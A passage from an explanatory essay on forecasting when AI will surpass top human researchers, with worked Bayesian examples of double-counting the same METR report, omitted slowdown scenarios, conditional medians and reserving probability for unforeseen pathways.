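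Generality and lasting goals may still be linked. According to the 2019 reply, discovering a single powerful learning algorithm would make an agent more likely, because someone could build a profitable one before services had met the demand. The calculation therefore uses a different chance of lasting goals in each case, since multiplying one overall chance of generality by one overall chance of goals would miss this link.

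### Counting the same evidence several times

Several of the shorter forecasts in November came from people who had read the same METR report. Lifland and colleagues call it their biggest source, and Mowshowitz describes many people revising their dates in response to it. He argues they should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their internal work was going.

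Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1:4, that AI will surpass the best human researchers by the end of 2027, and considers the METR report three times as likely if this will happen as if it won't. The report raises the odds to 3:4, or 43%. If the reader instead hears from three forecasters who all relied on the report and counts each as separate 3:1 evidence, the odds rise to 27:4, or 87%. The extra 44 percentage points come entirely from counting the same report three times.

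The forecasters' agreement still has some value, because each might have noticed a flaw in the report. It should count for less than three independent investigations, particularly since METR gave a wide range and only guessed at AI's share of the acceleration. The same caution applies to several extrapolations from one company's data. We would learn more if Lifland and colleagues agreed with a group that had measured the speed of research at a different company.

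### Leaving room for other possibilities

Forecasters can also leave out an outcome by assuming it won't happen. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their forecasts, even though they are calling for one. If there were a 30% chance of a slowdown, and a slowdown would certainly delay AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything until after 2027, their range of 35–65% would fall to about 25–46%.

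A median date can hide a similar condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, superforecasters gave a more distant AI milestone an 80% chance of happening, with a median year of 2047 if it does. This implies only about a 40% chance that it happens by 2047.

Some possibilities are missing from a list of pathways because nobody has thought of them. In 2019, a list that contained only goal-pursuing agents and narrow services had no place for a general model without lasting goals. A forecaster can allow for this kind of surprise by reserving some probability for "something else".

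Suppose she reserves 20% for something else and keeps the 2:3 odds between agents and services, so they get 32% and 48%. She then observes something that had a 10% chance if agents is right, 5% if services is right and, at a guess, 40% if something else is. Multiplying each starting share by these chances and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives 24% for agents, 18% for services and 59% for something else, after rounding. If she had listed only agents and services, the same observation would have left her with 57% for agents.
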